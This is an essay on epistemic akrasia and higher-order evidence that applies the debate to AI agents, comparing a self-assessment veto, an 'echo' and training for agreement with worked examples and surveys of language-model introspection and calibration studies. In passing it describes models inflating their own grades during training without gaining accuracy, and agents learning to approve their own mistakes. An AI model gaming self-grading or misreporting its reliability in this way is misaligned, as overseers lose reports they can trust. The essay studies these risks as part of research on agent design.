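The bridge agent stays put because it worries about its own logic, and it would do better to ignore that worry, but the logician who hears about her coffee would be foolish to ignore hers. Philosophers discuss such conflicts under the name "epistemic akrasia", which means believing something while judging that one's evidence doesn't justify the belief. Many think this is always irrational. Even if it is, a reasoner could escape it by giving up either the belief or the judgment, so anyone who thinks the reasoner should always keep the judgment needs a further argument.

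### What a warning does to a belief

Suppose a reasoner finds that 8,633 is 89 × 97 and then hears that its arithmetic is impaired. According to defeat views, the warning removes the reasoner's justification for believing that the number is composite, so it should drop the belief or at least hold it less firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* contrasts such cases with learning that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red. Someone who learns about the light loses her reason to think the wall is red, but she can still see that she responded sensibly to how it looked. The impaired reasoner can't be sure that it responded sensibly, because it now doubts whether its calculation ever supported the answer.

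Defeat views are hard to reconcile with other rules of reasoning. Even after the warning, the factors entail that 8,633 is composite. If a reasoner should believe what its evidence entails, giving up that belief because of the warning breaks a rule that still applies. The rule could be amended with an exception for warnings, but the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that a reasoner can also be warned about how it applies the amended rule, which then needs its own exception. The exceptions end only with a rule that no doubt can override, and if such rules exist, the original rule could equally have been one. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, finds this a powerful argument against the view that warnings can defeat beliefs without limit, but thinks that some defeat theories escape it.

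A defeat view can also undermine itself. If a reasoner hears that its philosophical judgment is impaired, the view implies that it should doubt the view itself. The reasoner could then stop following the view, but it would lose its reason for the doubt, and the cycle would start again. Christensen answers that the reasoner should keep following the correct principle even while it reasonably doubts that the principle is correct. The reasoner would then be akratic, so his defence of defeat allows some akrasia.

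Another explanation of defeat is that self-doubt prevents a person from using a reason but doesn't destroy it. *Dispossessing Defeat* gives the example of Jane, who deduces how much money she owes her friend Olga. If misleading news makes Jane doubt her deduction, then on this account the deduction still supports the figure, but she can no longer use it as her reason.

Level-splitting views, which Lasonen-Aarnio favours, hold that the belief and the doubt can both be justified. The factors justify believing that 8,633 is composite, and the warning justifies believing that the calculation was probably faulty. These views use all the reasoner's evidence, but they permit the akrasia that Titelbaum argues against. Sophie Horowitz objects that they would also let a reasoner dismiss doubts about its reliability by checking its answers against its own beliefs, like the driver who checks the fuel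 gauge against itself.

Not every mismatch between the two levels is so suspicious. In an example of Timothy Williamson's, Chloe looks at a clock without markings, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. She can see roughly where it points but not exactly. Suppose that, wherever the hand is, the rational response is a credence of 0.5 in the correct minute and 0.25 in each of its neighbours. The hand is at 20 minutes past, so Chloe's credence in "20" should be 0.5. But she also gives a credence of 0.25 each to 19 and 21, and in either of those cases her credence in "20" should have been 0.25. The rational credence she expects is therefore

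0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

So Chloe has the right credence while thinking it may be too high and can't be too low. Several philosophers conclude that akrasia is sometimes rational. Others reply that nobody can be rationally uncertain about what her evidence supports. Even if the example works, it shows little about warnings, because Chloe has no reason to think her eyesight or her reasoning is faulty.

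### The best habit for a reasoner that can't see its mistakes

Level-splitting seems to excuse a person who ignores a credible warning. In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio argues that such a person may keep her knowledge and still deserve criticism. Her example is Lobelia, who works through real forensic cases on a holiday in the Pyrenees and correctly concludes that Penelope committed a crime. A friend who is an expert in expedition medicine then tells her that the altitude has impaired her reasoning. The friend is mistaken, because people don't normally suffer from lack of oxygen at that height. Lobelia doesn't know this, but she keeps her belief anyway.

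Lasonen-Aarnio criticizes Lobelia's disposition, her tendency to respond this way across a range of situations. She evaluates a disposition by how well it does in normal cases of the relevant kind, compared with the other dispositions the person could have had. Lobelia's obstinacy preserves a true belief this time, but it would also preserve false ones after accurate warnings. An ideal disposition would give up beliefs only when the warning was accurate. To have it, Lobelia would need to be sensitive to mistakes she has failed to notice, which Lasonen-Aarnio thinks is impossible for ordinary people. Climbers check their knots every time for the same reason, since a climber who has tied one badly may not have noticed the mistake.

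That leaves a choice between keeping beliefs after such warnings and suspending judgment. Suppose Lobelia gets 100 warnings of this kind, 90 of them are accurate, and 80 of the impaired conclusions are false. If a true belief scores +1, a false one −2 and suspended judgment 0, keeping every belief scores 20 − 160 = −140, so suspending judgment is much better. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief is worse than a true one is good, but gives no figures.

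The result can change when the warning is weak. If only 10 of the 100 conclusions come from impaired reasoning and 9 of those are false, keeping every belief scores 91 − 18 = +73. Lasonen-Aarnio welcomes this, because almost any belief could rest on a mistake, and a reasoner that suspended judgment every time would never stop second-guessing itself. Under her standard, a reasoner therefore has grounds to ignore the remote doubts in Hume's regress.

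The argument supports heeding strong warnings whether or not they destroy anyone's justification. But it depends on what people can detect about their own errors, and other reasoners may differ.

### An agent with a useful internal signal

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that some artificial agents could do better than defer. He imagines an agent that examines a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, though it can't point to an error. The warning is misleading, but the agent can't know that. Agolli uses "self-assessment" for the part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified. The self-assessment accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion. A designer could prevent this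 with a veto, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

Agolli describes a "dissociated" agent that is sensitive to its own errors but can't use that sensitivity when it assesses itself, whereas we usually assume a person can. Some internal signal, perhaps a measure of confidence, carries information about whether the agent's reasoning was sound, and it affects which conclusions the agent keeps when challenged. When the agent assesses itself, it has access to neither this signal nor a record of how often it was right to keep a challenged conclusion.

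Suppose the agent has received warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions. Of these, 100 are well-founded, meaning the reasoning behind them was sound, and 900 are ill-founded. For simplicity, assume that all the well-founded conclusions are true and all the ill-founded ones are false. The signal is present for 95 of the well-founded conclusions (95%) and 45 of the ill-founded ones (5%). The agent gains a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses a point for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores 0 for giving up a conclusion.

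| Policy after a warning | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

An agent without the signal scores 0 if it defers and −800 if it keeps its conclusions, so it should defer, as Lasonen-Aarnio says. An agent that follows the signal scores +50. About 68% of the conclusions it keeps are well-founded, compared with 10% of all those it received warnings about. Even an imperfect disposition scores better than deference if it separates good conclusions from bad ones well enough.

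"Well enough" is a demanding standard here, because the ill-founded conclusions are so common. Following the signal beats giving up every conclusion only if

P(signal | well-founded) / P(signal | ill-founded) > (900 × cost of keeping an ill-founded conclusion) / (100 × gain from keeping a well-founded one)

If a bad conclusion loses as much as a good one gains, the signal has to be more than nine times as likely in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones for the agent to gain by following it. In the example it is 19 times as likely. A signal present in 80% of the well-founded cases and 10% of the ill-founded ones is only eight times as likely, so an agent that followed it would keep 80 good conclusions and 90 bad ones, for a score of −10.

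### How a reliable critic can make things worse

So far, the self-assessment has relied only on the evaluator's record. Agolli next gives it an additional cue, such as a favourable result from a fallible check of the disputed inference. The process that keeps or drops conclusions doesn't use this cue. The same 1,000 cases then divide as follows.

| Signal | Cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent's response | Self-assessment |
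|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The self-assessment approves a conclusion if, judging by the cue alone, the conclusion is more likely than not to be well-founded. It therefore approves the 60 conclusions where the cue is present, 40 of which are well-founded, and rejects the 940 where the cue is absent, 60 of which are well-founded. It is right about 40 of the conclusions it approves and 880 of those it rejects, or 920 of the 1,000.

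But the veto affects only conclusions that the agent would keep and the self-assessment rejects. It would remove 101 conclusions, of which 57 are well-founded and 44 ill-founded, and lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. A 92% success rate does not prevent this, because the disputed cases are not a random sample. The agent keeps a conclusion only when its signal is present, so the disagreements are concentrated where the self-assessment lacks useful information.

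The loss depends on counting both kinds of mistake equally. If the penalty for keeping an ill-founded conclusion were two points instead of one, following the signal would score 95 − 90 = 5, and adding the veto would raise the score to 38 − 2 = 36. The veto improves the score once the penalty for keeping a bad conclusion is more than about 1.3 times the credit for keeping a good one. Agolli acknowledges that his figures depend on equal weights and claims only to show what is possible. In practice, either mistake could be the more serious one. Missing a real security flaw might do far more harm than spending an hour on a false alarm, while acting on a false accusation of fraud might do more harm than overlooking a true one.

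Even with equal weights, the rejections contain useful information. Of the 39 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment approves, only one is ill-founded, compared with 44 of the 101 disputed ones. Suppose the agent gains one point for each well-founded conclusion it reports to others and loses one for each ill-founded one. It can also check whether a conclusion is well-founded before reporting it, which deducts 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked earns 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them first and reporting only the well-founded ones earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 approved conclusions, checking would reduce the total from 37 to 30.2. The agent therefore does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and checks the ones it judges unjustified, which it can do while remaining akratic.

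The conflict would disappear if the agent could use the signal when assessing itself. It would then find that 57 in 101 of the disputed conclusions, more than half, are well-founded, and it would approve them. Whether the agent is irrational until then depends partly on whether the signal counts as evidence it has. If it does, and the evidence is strong enough, the negative judgment is mistaken, and even a supporter of defeat views could oppose the veto. If the signal is more like a reason the agent can't access, as in Jane's case, the agent has a useful competence but perhaps no justification for relying on it. Agolli leaves that question open.

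### Why agreement is the wrong target

Agolli compares the agent that found the security flaw with one that audits accounts. The auditing agent sees that two ledger entries share an identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. When the agent assesses its own reasoning, it correctly rejects the conclusion, but it keeps the conclusion anyway. Both agents are akratic, perhaps equally often, but only the auditing agent should have to withdraw its conclusion.

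He makes the point more precise with two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions each. In each group, 100 conclusions are well-founded, the agent keeps 140, and the self-assessment rejects all 1,000. Of the 140 kept, 95 are well-founded in the first group and 45 in the second. A veto lowers the score from +50 to 0 in the first group and raises it from −50 to 0 in the second. Someone who saw only the warnings' overall accuracy, the agent's choices and the self-assessment's verdicts could not tell the groups apart.

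Agolli calls the opposite of the veto the echo. It makes the self-assessment approve whatever conclusion the agent keeps. The echo would help in the first group and do harm in the second. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree has the same weakness, because the agent can earn the reward either by reasoning better or by learning to approve its own mistakes. No study has tested this kind of training directly, but Agolli cites related results. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that language models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting (2025) found that when models' own grades determined their rewards in training, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

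Under the principle Agolli calls Comparative Authority, a conclusion deserves scrutiny when an agent keeps it but the agent's self-assessment rejects it. The self-assessment should be able to force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this power makes the agent better at separating sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. When there is a conflict, the agent should therefore investigate the disputed step using a different method from the one that produced it.

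Under the principle, the self-assessment should also have access to the signal, or to a record of how well the agent's decisions to keep conclusions have turned out. Such a record could satisfy Christensen's Independence principle because it would come from comparing past decisions with the facts, not with the agent's own opinions. Using it would therefore differ from what Horowitz's reasoner does in clearing itself of suspicion, though the two may look alike. The self-assessment must also keep some checks of its own because, as with voting between runs, a check that can only repeat the original answer adds nothing.

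Finally, Agolli lets a doubt restrict the agent's actions more than its beliefs. An agent might reasonably keep a disputed conclusion but mark it as contested in a report, or postpone an irreversible action. This seems sensible, since the harm from a mistake depends on how the agent uses the conclusion. A cautious designer also has less reason to want the veto, because they can guard against harmful actions without making the agent discard its conclusions.

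### What language models can detect about their own errors

Whether any existing agent is dissociated is an empirical question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) provide part of the evidence in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained small classifiers to predict, from a language model's internal states, whether the answer it had just given was right. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

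On a set of general-knowledge questions, the classifier scored 0.85 for the model Mistral-7b-instruct, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The gap was larger on mathematical questions, at 0.92 against 0.60. But some of this information is easy to find without a classifier. For another model, Llama 3-8b-instruct, the classifier scored 0.95 on the mathematical questions, and the probabilities that the model had assigned to the words of its answer scored 0.89.

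A classifier trained on one kind of task worked poorly on tasks that required different skills, so Orgad and colleagues found no single internal mark of error. They tested small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger models may differ. The classifiers show only that the models contain information about their errors, not that the models use it. In some cases, a classifier could identify the right answer from a model's internal states even though the model consistently gave a wrong one.

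Agolli cites experiments by Kumaran and colleagues as evidence that models use such information. In 2025, they found that a model's confidence in an answer, measured from its word probabilities, predicted whether contrary advice would change the answer. The model changed its mind easily when its confidence was below a certain level and resisted when it was higher. In 2026, they reported causal evidence that internal representations of confidence drive a model's decisions to decline to answer. Wang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that the confidence models express in words does not guide those decisions, even when the penalty for a mistake makes declining the best choice. These results suggest the kind of split Agolli has in mind, although they come from different experiments.

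Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how well models can report on their internal states by planting known patterns inside them and asking whether they noticed anything. To get a pattern for text in capital letters, for instance, he subtracted a model's internal activity on a comparison text from its activity on a text in capitals. He then added the difference to the model's activity while it answered a question about injected thoughts. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern and connected it with loudness or shouting before anything it had written could have revealed the pattern.

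The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey planted it at the most effective location and strength. None of the models in regular use claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without a planted concept. A report of a planted concept was therefore good evidence that there was one, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that there was none. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

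Two studies from 2026 extend these results to models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Macar and colleagues again found modest rates of detection and no false reports. The ability was missing from models that had only learned to predict text, and appeared during the later training that turns them into assistants. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect that something abnormal has happened even when they can't reliably identify it. When they name the wrong concept, it tends to be a common, concrete one. A planted concept isn't a reasoning error, so these experiments don't measure self-assessment directly. But if models detect their reasoning errors in the same way, they may be able to warn of a mistake without finding it, like the evaluator that warns about the software investigation.

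More time to think doesn't reliably help a model recognize a wrong answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four models to state their confidence in their answers. The models reason in writing before they answer, yet they often claimed more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. In the two models tested with different amounts of reasoning, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration on average. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points and the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 5.5 points.

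The result was different for questions that a model got wrong however long it reasoned. As reasoning increased from the lowest level to the highest, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy on these questions was zero, so the gap equals the model's average confidence, and the extra reasoning made both models more confident in wrong answers.

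For three of the four models, Mei and colleagues also gave the written reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to state its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially when the instructions were to look for flaws. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures may be out of date. Still, they show that the same self-review can improve one model's calibration and worsen another's, which is a reason to test a veto on each system before relying on it.

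### What a direct test would need

As Agolli points out, all these studies concern whether answers are correct, while his argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. A signal of correctness would support keeping the conclusion that 8,633 is composite even if the reasoner reached it by wrongly thinking that 7 divides the number. It would also support dropping a false conclusion that a reasoner reached soundly from misleading information. No study has yet measured a signal of soundness, or shown that such a signal affects which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning but can't be used in the model's self-assessment.

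Agolli suggests starting with investigations whose soundness the researchers already know, including some that reach true conclusions through bad reasoning and some that reach false conclusions through good reasoning. The researchers would then add warnings that vary in accuracy, source record and assertiveness. They would need to measure the signal among the conclusions that fail the self-assessment, because those are the ones a veto could remove. In his example, the signal is present in 57 of the 60 well-founded conclusions in that group and 44 of the 880 ill-founded ones. It is again 19 times as likely in well-founded cases, but with equal weights it now has to be more than 14.7 times as likely.

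A second experiment would strengthen or suppress the signal while keeping the warning the same. If the agent is dissociated, this should change which conclusions it keeps but not its self-assessment. Changing the evaluator's record while keeping a strong signal the same should change the self-assessment but not which conclusions the agent keeps. Such a result would also help answer the objection that a language model doesn't have conflicting beliefs and merely gives different answers to different prompts. Agolli thinks a belief must also guide the agent's further reasoning and actions, but his argument about design would still apply even if the conflict were only between the outputs of two processes.

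Researchers could also compare a veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment that has access to the signal but keeps its own checks. Agolli predicts that the veto will make agents discard more well-founded conclusions after misleading warnings, and that access to the signal will reduce conflicts without making agents' choices less accurate. A model might learn to report approval while still being able to find the mistake, so the researchers should also ask it to locate errors in some other way. If the signal proved too weak among the disputed conclusions, the case for deferring to warnings would apply to these agents as it does to Lobelia.
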